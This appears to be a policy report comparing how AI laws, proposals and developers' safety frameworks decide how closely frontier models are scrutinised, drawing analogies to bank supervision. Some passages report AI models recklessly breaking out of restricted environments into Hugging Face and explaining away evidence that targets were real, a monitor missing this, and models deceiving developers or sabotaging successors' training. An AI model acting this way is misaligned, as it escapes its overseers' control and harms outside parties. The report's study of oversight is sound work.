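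Testers also have to check the safeguards that will be running in deployment. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found in July, but it had left them off to see what the models could do. It later tested several kinds of protection on the three main incidents. One set of filters would have blocked all three, and another would have blocked two. A new monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident, because it classified the surroundings as simulated based on that reasoning.

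Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed as well. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. Six weeks later, after more experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It also said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A rating based on Anthropic's first account would have been too favourable.

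The best rule is therefore to judge a deployment's consequence as if it had no safeguards, except for limits on damage that an outsider has tested in the same set-up. The exception should lapse when the model, its tools or its permissions change. Reviewers can still consider other safeguards when they estimate the probability of harm or decide whether to permit a deployment. Keeping the two judgments separate is practical, since OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a scorecard that already records a model's capability separately from the risk left after safeguards.

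Reviewers should also consider whether a safeguard could increase risk. The Toronto Centre, which helps financial supervisors put risk-based supervision into practice, says a common difficulty is deciding whether weak controls can raise a firm's net risk above its inherent risk. With AI, this could happen if staff stopped checking an agent's work because they trusted a monitor that didn't catch much.

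Testing takes time from the same small pool of experts, so agencies couldn't offer it to everyone. They could reserve it for systems in the highest classes, where a move to a lower class would save weeks of review. Small developers might struggle to pay for a test, but most of their systems would be in a low class without one.

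## What sets the depth of scrutiny in frontier AI laws and proposals

An agency can give the most consequential AI systems the longest reviews only if it has the legal power to review them. California and New York have passed laws that specify in detail which developers must publish safety documents, but leave open how closely anyone should check those documents. The European Union has gone further, and researchers have proposed going further still. These laws and proposals differ in what brings a developer under the rules, what determines the depth of the examination, and how much persuasive documentation can reduce that depth.

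### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The main trigger is training compute. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will.

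The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most of these describe the model itself: its number of parameters, its training data and compute, its types of input and output, and its performance in tests, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. For the remaining criteria, which concern reach, the Commission looks at the number of registered users and presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. The EU could therefore designate a modest model that many companies depend on.

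A strong document can keep a model out of the class. When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties don't apply. This is stricter than letting Boeing rate its own software, because the provider has to convince the Commission. But the provider chooses the evidence, and a safety unit of about 40 people may struggle to check it.

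All providers in the class have the same basic duties. They must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Code of Practice, which the EU finalised in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance and describes these duties in more detail. Signatories must generally have independent evaluators test their models too. They can skip this if they show that a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer largely writes the safety comparison used to justify the first exemption, although repeating every outside test after a trivial update would be wasteful.

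Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission run its own tests on two grounds. The first is that a provider's answers to a request for information are insufficient to judge compliance, so thorough documentation can remove this ground. The second is to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, and it applies however good the provider's documents are. The Act therefore allows the Commission to examine the most consequential models most closely but does not require it to.

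The Act also has a gap for models that a developer keeps to itself. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that tools a company builds only for its own use and doesn't intend to put on the market remain largely outside any formal regime.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature passed a broader version in 2025, then rewrote it to match California's law more closely (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

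Both laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most duties fall only on "large" ones, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The final text of New York's law, *S. 8828*, defines catastrophic risk by its consequences: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's law uses the same figures. The definition determines what developers have to write about, but not which developers the law covers or how closely anyone examines them.

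A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. In New York, the report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluation, so a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that there was none.

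Neither state provides for routine examinations, so a developer cannot reduce scrutiny by writing a good document. Prosecutors can act against developers that publish nothing, make materially false statements or break their own frameworks. Enforcing companies' own frameworks gives them an incentive to promise little. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's law lists ten topics that a framework must cover in detail, but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards themselves.

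The revenue line also leaves out some capable developers. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations after a year with $400 million in revenue. In New York it must publish its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or any risk assessment, however many people use the model. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales would get the same treatment. Sparing small companies the cost of compliance is a reasonable aim, but a company that can pay for such a training run can probably afford to write a safety framework.

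### What New York's financial regulator can do

New York has put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, but the final text gives the office much weaker powers than those used in a bank examination. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years listing the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

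The office has to review reports of critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to review the quarterly summaries. The law also gives the office no express power to test a model, interview staff or demand the full assessment behind a summary. The office can write regulations, and the law specifically mentions additional reporting and publication requirements, so the office could ask for longer documents more easily than it could inspect a model. Governor Kathy Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

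Incident reports may not provide much information either, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most kinds involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether a similar event counted would depend mainly on that exception. The developer would be the first to judge whether the risk had materially increased.

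The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026. It opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). However, large developers must pay the office's costs in proportional shares, an arrangement that California's law lacks, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The office could therefore grow without competing for tax money, an advantage it shares with bank supervisors.

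Other states may be able to use the information New York collects, because the law lets the office share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would let more states benefit from scarce expertise, although the experts would still be reading what developers had chosen to write.

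### Illinois adds auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to adopt this kind of law, with nearly the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California and New York have no comparable requirement. New York's bill originally included a role for auditors, but legislators removed it.

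Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. This is an improvement because someone outside the company will compare the developer's documents with its conduct, and a polished framework won't exempt it from that check. But revenue alone determines which developers are audited. The audit also checks compliance, so a developer that follows a weak framework might do well. The word "audit" could describe either Brundage and colleagues' limited audits or their moderate ones, which differ greatly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

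A federal executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The federal government's own testing programme, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary, and its classified hacking test ties scrutiny to only one dangerous ability. Britain has no comparable statute, and its AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent.

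### Covering companies instead of models

All of these state laws rely partly on training compute, which is becoming harder to measure and less informative. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, proposes covering developers as companies instead, perhaps once their annual spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount.

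Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Around the time such a bill would have taken effect, most people would have expected the next important models to be much larger. Instead, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

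Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, and whether to count repeated computing when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. If models keep learning after release, it is unclear when training ends. New York's law settles part of this by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention artificial data or restarts. States with identical thresholds could disagree about whether they cover the same model, and companies could choose a counting method that kept their models just below the threshold.

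A company's spending is easier to check, and rules for the whole company can cover risks that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging security systems. But a spending trigger can also miss small, capable developers, such as a team that might spend very little retraining a powerful open-weight model for hacking. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with the five to ten American firms at the frontier and don't want their approach to be the only form of AI regulation.

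A capability test could catch the small team. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can write one yet, because researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Their objection is stronger for deception than for hacking, since the federal government already tests models for hacking ability. Combining a spending trigger with a separate hacking test would probably miss less than using either alone.

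Their proposal deliberately leaves open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from light reporting to strict controls. It therefore addresses only which companies to cover, and regulators would still need a way to decide which company, or which of its models, to examine most closely.

### Supervisors with discretion

Wills would let supervisors decide how closely to scrutinise a developer. Lawmakers would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on the developer's activities and tests. They could then request more information about anything that worried them, observe internal meetings and, in serious cases, delay a release or revoke a licence. They could also learn about new capabilities before the public did and see how developers were using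 AI internally.

This arrangement allows deep scrutiny where it matters but doesn't guarantee it. Wills sees an advantage in letting companies earn lighter oversight by being forthcoming and responsive. The FSA offered much the same thing with its regulatory dividend, and HBOS qualified for it. Supervisors need cooperation because they depend on companies for much of what they know. They could reward cooperation in less risky ways, such as by dropping duplicate requests or answering companies' questions faster, while still testing the systems.

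Discretion can also make supervision arbitrary or biased and leave companies unsure how to comply. Mehta describes a worse possibility, in which officials use safety reporting to spy on companies' capabilities or to punish companies that have fallen out of political favour. His remedies include legal limits on how officials use the information, appeals to a court, and powers that expire unless legislators renew them. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's fuller article, would limit supervision to cases where it can achieve the regulatory goal, no other kind of regulation can, and the goal matters enough to justify the risks of discretion.

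For frontier AI, the last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a supervisor needs experts whom governments struggle to hire. Wills suggests that public service and the chance to make important decisions could attract people despite lower pay. That will work for some, but supervisors may still defer too much to companies that know more than they do and might later employ them. Closer contact can worsen this problem, which is called regulatory capture.

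### A permanent team for each developer

Dedicated continuous supervision would make one part of the decision automatic by giving each leading developer its own permanent team, like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Between regular reports and occasional deep examinations, the team would monitor live data with software and make unscheduled inquiries. It would gradually learn how the company worked and whom to ask. Its members could do most of this remotely, but they might visit the company for tests that require access to a model's internal workings.

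Such a team would be most useful for risks that arise between releases. An evaluator who arrives two weeks before a launch can't see what a model did during six months of internal use, but a supervisor who is already receiving the company's monitoring data might.

Under this arrangement, a developer with good documentation would still have a supervisory team, but the documentation could affect what the team did. Supervisors of this kind usually start by assessing a firm's process for managing risk, then test the underlying risks if something looks wrong. PwC's report on HBOS shows the weakness of that order, because a convincing description of the process can postpone the tests. The team should therefore have to repeat some of the developer's safety tests every year, whether or not anything looks wrong.

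If each team had 15 to 20 people, as at the Federal Reserve, overseeing five developers would require 75 to 100 people. A large government could afford this, particularly if developers paid, but only while few companies needed a team. As the number grew, the government would have to reserve permanent teams for some companies and review the rest periodically. Regulatory capture is also a bigger danger when officials spend years with the same company. Moving them regularly would reduce that danger, but would also lose some of the knowledge that justified a permanent team.

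### Self-regulation and supervision by contract

Developers could also fund scrutiny by experts who don't work for the government. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. The new body could require every member to test its models before release, for example by having outside experts attack them. Industry funding would let it pay its experts market wages. A common rule would also help companies that want to test more but fear losing customers to a faster competitor.

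Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the government agency. Staff on loan from the companies could serve on the committees that write the audit rules. This would bring in knowledge that the government lacks, but it would also let companies help decide how closely auditors examine them. As the proposal argues, a formal process would at least be visible, unlike the private lobbying companies already use to influence policy, but visibility wouldn't stop them from writing weak rules. A government agency could reduce the problem by setting the minimum depth of an audit itself and leaving the technical methods to the committees.

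*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a contract. An independent team inside each developer would have the same access as an employee and could stop the developer from training above a compute threshold, releasing a model above a capability level, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. All participating companies would pay into one fund, so that none paid its own supervisors directly. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, and then an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

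The proposal also limits a developer's influence over the depth of a review. The independent body would define in advance what counted as complete, and the developer couldn't set the deadline. Each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long outsiders took to check it, and would commit to finishing specified checks before its next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to know whether a company is building new systems before anyone has dealt with the problems found in the last one. They don't treat either duration as a measure of safety, since a long review can be poor.

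A contract binds only the companies that sign it. A developer that faced an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work to another country, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. They also worry that careful companies would fall behind, so they propose activating the stopping powers only after enough developers have signed. They see the contract as a way to build expertise while legislators write a law. New York's banks had a similar arrangement before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined members and could expel those that failed. Swiss supervisors, by contrast, had strong legal powers over Credit Suisse but did not use the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt its ideas.

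### Buffers modelled on bank capital

Mehta's proposal uses a formula to decide how much testing and protection a model needs. It is for models that developers use internally, and adapts the Basel rules, under which banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. Its main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies three quantities:

ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous system in the industry. Reach uses the same scale and compares the number of users and other systems a model could affect with the number for the most widely deployed model. Mehta adds a range to each estimate and uses the high end, so a developer that reveals less gets a higher score.

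In Mehta's invented example, about 400 researchers use a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model can change code that ends up in the company's products, and its developer has disclosed only some of the tools it can use. The strictest tier starts at a score of 5 × 10^25. The first two rows below come from the example, and the other two show what would happen if the developer resolved only one uncertainty and the best estimate proved right.

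| Information available | Autonomy | Reach | Score | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates of both | 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10^25 | No |
| High end of both ranges | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Autonomy settled, reach uncertain | 0.70 | 0.25 | 5.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reach settled, autonomy uncertain | 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |

Mehta attributes the model's place in the strictest tier to partial disclosure. In the third row, the model stays in that tier even with full information about its tools, because its reach is still uncertain. The developer would gain more by showing exactly which products the model could affect. This incentive is useful because reach is close to what reviewers need to know about consequence.

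A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model fail, with less credit for testers who work for the developer or have limited access. In the example, testers worked 1,680 hours, but the developer's own team worked 1,200 of them, and each of those counts as only 0.3 hours. After all adjustments, the total is 588 hours, short of the 1,000 required. The model also fails a third standard, for robustness, because it behaves too inconsistently on long tasks. The developer would have to suspend the model's access to product code, stop adding users and pay for an independent evaluation.

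A document can therefore reduce scrutiny under this system, but mainly by supplying facts that outsiders can check. Developers may still choose favourable facts. Banks did this with their own risk models, so regulators set a limit in the latest Basel rules: a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. As an equivalent for AI, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, along with audits and penalties for false figures.

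Another problem with multiplication is that a very capable model in a closed test environment scores close to zero, because it has almost no reach. Mehta would set a small minimum reach for models above a certain capability. That minimum would have to be more than nominal, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were also supposed to be in a restricted environment.

Mehta admits that the measures are "estimates layered on estimates" and could provide false assurance. Nobody can audit an AI model's autonomy the way they can audit a bank's assets, which appear in accounts that must balance. He would therefore start with a voluntary trial and use practice emergencies to test whether the measures help. Under the proposal, regulators could also designate a few developers as systemically important and set stricter requirements for each company as a whole, regardless of any one model's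 score. This part could work without the formula.

### Graded audits

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance show how deep an audit goes, so readers know how much to trust a favourable result. A limited audit can reveal that a model writes working attack code in standard tests, but it can't reliably show whether staff follow the written safety policy. A moderate audit can detect carelessness and selective reporting of test results but could still miss a training run the company never mentioned. Only the two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate concealment, and the highest should work even against a company determined to cheat.

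Auditors rely less on the company's documentation at each higher level. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what it is hiding. Their conclusions should also expire when the system changes significantly.

Brundage and colleagues recommend starting points but don't try to settle which developers need which level. They suggest that the "most advanced" developers might be those that have produced a system within three months of the best in the past year. This measures performance, so it could put a highly capable mathematics model with few users ahead of a slightly older assistant that runs in thousands of hospitals. They also say that auditors' access should be proportional to the risks people believe a system poses before the audit. Those beliefs could reflect the consequences of deployment, but also the developer's own account of its safeguards.

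Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the company they audit usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues would limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one client, require staff to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and create a body to inspect the auditors. At the high level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. These safeguards would raise the cost of audits, and there are already too few people qualified to do them.

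### How the regimes compare

| Regime | What triggers coverage | What sets the depth of examination | Can a strong document reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The model's class, then the Commission's choice of what to test | Yes, by disputing the class, excusing outside tests or satisfying a request for information |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Left open | There is no routine examination to reduce |
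| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Left open, except for review of incident reports | There is no routine examination to reduce |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same as California | A yearly compliance audit from 2028 for large developers | Not the duty to have an audit |
| US voluntary testing | A classified hacking test | Up to 30 days' access, if the developer agrees | Unclear, because the threshold and methods are not public |
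| Rules for whole companies | Spending on AI research or computing | Left open | Left open |
| Supervision with discretion | Training compute or a similar measure | Supervisors' judgement | Yes, if openness earns lighter oversight |
| Permanent teams | Being one of a few leading developers | A fixed team, then its judgement | It could delay deeper tests, but not remove the team |
| Industry self-regulator | Membership | Rules from the board and its committees | Left open |
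| Supervision by contract | Signing the contract | A review that an independent body defines in advance | It should not |
| Capital-style buffers | Internal use at a frontier developer | Compute, autonomy, reach, testing and robustness | Yes, by replacing cautious estimates with facts |
| Graded audits | Being at or near the frontier | The level of assurance | Less at each higher level |

The California and New York laws determine only who must file and publish documents. Rules for whole companies would do the same until someone added requirements. In the other regimes, scrutiny depends on class membership, an official's judgement or a formula, and few of them account for how much harm a particular deployment could do. The clearest exceptions are the EU's criteria on users and Mehta's measure of reach.

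Lawmakers could base the depth of audits on potential harm without changing which developers an existing law covers. Illinois, for instance, could keep its revenue threshold and require a moderate audit for the developers whose systems could do the most harm. If six developers each paid $600,000 for a limited audit, the total would be $3.6 million a year. Moving two of them to a $1 million moderate audit would raise the total to $4.4 million. Finding enough qualified auditors would probably be harder than covering the extra $800,000.

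## How AI developers set the depth of their own reviews

Because there are few qualified outside auditors, developers still do much of the checking themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own safety frameworks, under which they decide which models to examine more closely, who examines them and when to involve outsiders. Banks have been making similar decisions for longer about the mathematical models they use to approve loans and set prices.

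### Anthropic's regular risk reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Three depend on whether a model can help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare experts who could develop new ones, or automate research. The fourth, for misalignment, also depends on how people use the model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that can access sensitive assets, and that might plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors.

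Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its released models and on internal models that it judges significantly riskier than those it has already covered. The report includes any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly more risk.

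Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether it is adequate and what to do about the models. They need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, only if their case depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway. Requiring approval in that situation is sensible, because a company in a race can nearly always make that argument.

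Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review of any report. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive an almost complete report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive has approved the report, so the review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

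A persuasive Risk Report can't postpone the next one, so it mainly informs the decision about release. It may still affect how much testing Anthropic does, because the policy doesn't fix the tests in advance. In 2024 the company stopped relying on preset tests because it thought they could miss new risks. It instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter schedule favoured frequent testing over thorough testing.

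Anthropic has sometimes examined a model closely even after a favourable finding. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research that the policy set at the time. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

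### OpenAI's thresholds and existing reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using this framework in September 2026, when it gave a model called Astra its first Critical rating, for hacking.

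OpenAI staff run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies or experts trying to get dangerous help from the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group assesses a second document, the Safeguards Report. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

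OpenAI's framework covers a new or updated deployment if it might plausibly reach a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risks. A good report can therefore reduce later testing. This saves time when two products really are alike, because the same filter doesn't need to be tested again for each one. But OpenAI decides whether they are alike, partly by reading its own earlier report.

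OpenAI has outsiders test models or safeguards if it thinks this is warranted and suitable testers are available. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, contains no firmer commitment to outside testing. The framework also provides for lighter tests when OpenAI updates a model or suspects that the model's risks have changed.

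After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began to base scrutiny more on what a model could reach. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, which left out some runs where models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter rules, under which monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so OpenAI has a reason to choose that work carefully. In August, the company said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect these changes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

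### Google's test for later versions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses, covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. Version 3.1 sets "critical" capability levels for severe risks and, in some areas, lower "tracked" levels for significant risks.

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the added capability could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The stronger those reasons look, the more a model can improve without another full assessment, so a persuasive internal document can reduce testing, as it can at OpenAI.

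How people will use a model can also affect how closely Google reviews it. The company may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. For models that can speed up AI research or might be misaligned, Google also assesses safeguards before "high-risk" internal use. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases.

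When a model reaches a critical level, Google prepares a safety case. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, reports that an internal body must approve the safety case before broad release. Google involves outsiders where it considers this appropriate, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version as an improvement but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

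| Developer | What prompts a closer look | Who writes and who decides | When outsiders take part | Can a persuasive report reduce testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report every 3–6 months; a significantly more capable release or riskier internal model | Internal experts write; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Required for a heavily redacted report on a model that can automate AI research, or if the trust asks | It can't delay the next report, but the choice of tests is open |
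| OpenAI | A deployment that might reach a threshold and that no existing Safeguards Report covers | Staff write; the advisory group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | When OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible | Yes |
| Google | The first external release of a frontier model; later versions that undermine the earlier reasoning | Google writes; an internal body decides | Where Google thinks it appropriate | Yes, for later versions |

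### How banks sort their own models

A bank can use the same model for trivial and important decisions. Suppose a model predicts which borrowers will fail to repay and underestimates losses by £1 for every £100 lent. The error wastes some postage if the bank uses the model to choose who receives an advertising leaflet, but it costs £50 million if the bank uses the model to approve £5 billion of mortgages.

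Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published a supervisory statement, SS1/23, in 2023 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The regulator expects these banks to put each model in a tier based on its materiality and complexity. Materiality includes how much money or how many customers the model affects, and how much its results matter to the bank's decisions. Complexity includes the quality of the data and how hard the model is to explain. Models in higher tiers should get more rigorous validation, in which people who didn't build them check that they work as intended. The regulator also expects an objective and informed person to review the tiering periodically.

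American regulators took a similar approach in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. They wanted more rigorous validation for more important models, and they wanted people with no stake in the result to do it. They accepted that a model's developers might be the best people to do some of the work, provided an independent reviewer examined it critically and made further checks.

The tier a bank assigns a model depends heavily on what the bank does with it, while AI developers mostly start from what a model could do and consider its use afterwards. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a mortgage model can't help anyone make a weapon. Banks can also compare a model's predictions with what borrowers later did, but nobody can check a forecast about AI-assisted catastrophe that way.

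### A chat product becomes an agent

Suppose a developer releases a model in March as a chat product, and tests put it below every dangerous-capability threshold. In June the developer gives the same model tools and sells it to 2,000 companies as an agent that can read email, change records and make payments. Nobody has retrained the model, but it can now do much more damage. A bank following SS1/23 would have good reason to move it to a higher tier, because more money and more important decisions would depend on it.

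Under OpenAI's framework, significant new features call for a new review if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. But OpenAI tries to test models with the best available tools from the start, so staff could argue that the March report already covers the agent. The Safety Advisory Group would settle any doubt. If the group decided the agent had reached the High threshold for hacking, OpenAI would have to examine safeguards such as the agent's permissions, the monitoring of its actions and the requirements for human approval.

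OpenAI might also conclude that the harm was too small for the Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent's misdirecting $2 billion would fall far short of that, but it could count under the company's Frontier Governance Framework, which sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. For models under the EU AI Act, that framework also provides for an updated report if a new use materially increases the risk.

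If an existing model is given tools that turn it into an agent, Google might not need to repeat its full assessment, since the model itself hasn't changed, but it would have to decide whether the tools amounted to a meaningful new capability. Under Google's framework, a model below every threshold poses an acceptable risk for further deployment, whether it answers trivia questions or makes payments. The first assessment is supposed to cover the systems that people will probably build with the model, so a good one would have included the agent. If it didn't, the framework has no clear trigger for another review. A single family of models can end up in very different products. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Gemini also writes advertising copy.

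Anthropic's policy wouldn't require a separate analysis in June, because the model is no more capable than it was in March. The agent would appear in the next Risk Report. Each report can describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report is due within six months. If the agent launched just after the date one report covered, customers might use it for about seven months before a report discussed it.

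That next report could treat the agent quite differently, since Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends partly on how much people rely on an AI and what it can access. An agent handling payments at 2,000 small companies probably wouldn't meet the threshold, which concerns global catastrophe, but the same agent working inside a defence ministry might.

These frameworks deal only with the worst risks, and each company has other safety policies. A security team could examine the agent thoroughly in June even if none of the three frameworks required it. But that decision would depend on a process that outsiders know less about.

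### When the people who want to launch also judge the danger

In all three companies, insiders decide how dangerous a product is and therefore how closely to examine it. A high rating can delay a launch, increase costs and let a competitor get ahead. These pressures can influence the rating even when everyone is honest. A product manager who sincerely believes that customers will check every payment will describe a less dangerous agent than a manager who expects them to approve payments without looking.

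Vague thresholds leave developers more room for optimism. Pistillo reports that critics of OpenAI's earlier framework thought readers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons meant. The 2025 version uses a similar phrase, "meaningful counterfactual assistance". The British government has recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them.

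The internal reviewers also depend on the executives they advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair, mostly for one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. A member who kept recommending delays might not be reappointed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

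Developers can also change their thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and twice revised its definition of automated AI research. A model can cross this threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If progress would have slowed to a third of its old pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the old pace, they would have tripled its speed. Anthropic clarified in July that this would not count, arguing that progress would probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has an interest in how the threshold is defined because it helps determine when the company must bring in an outside reviewer.

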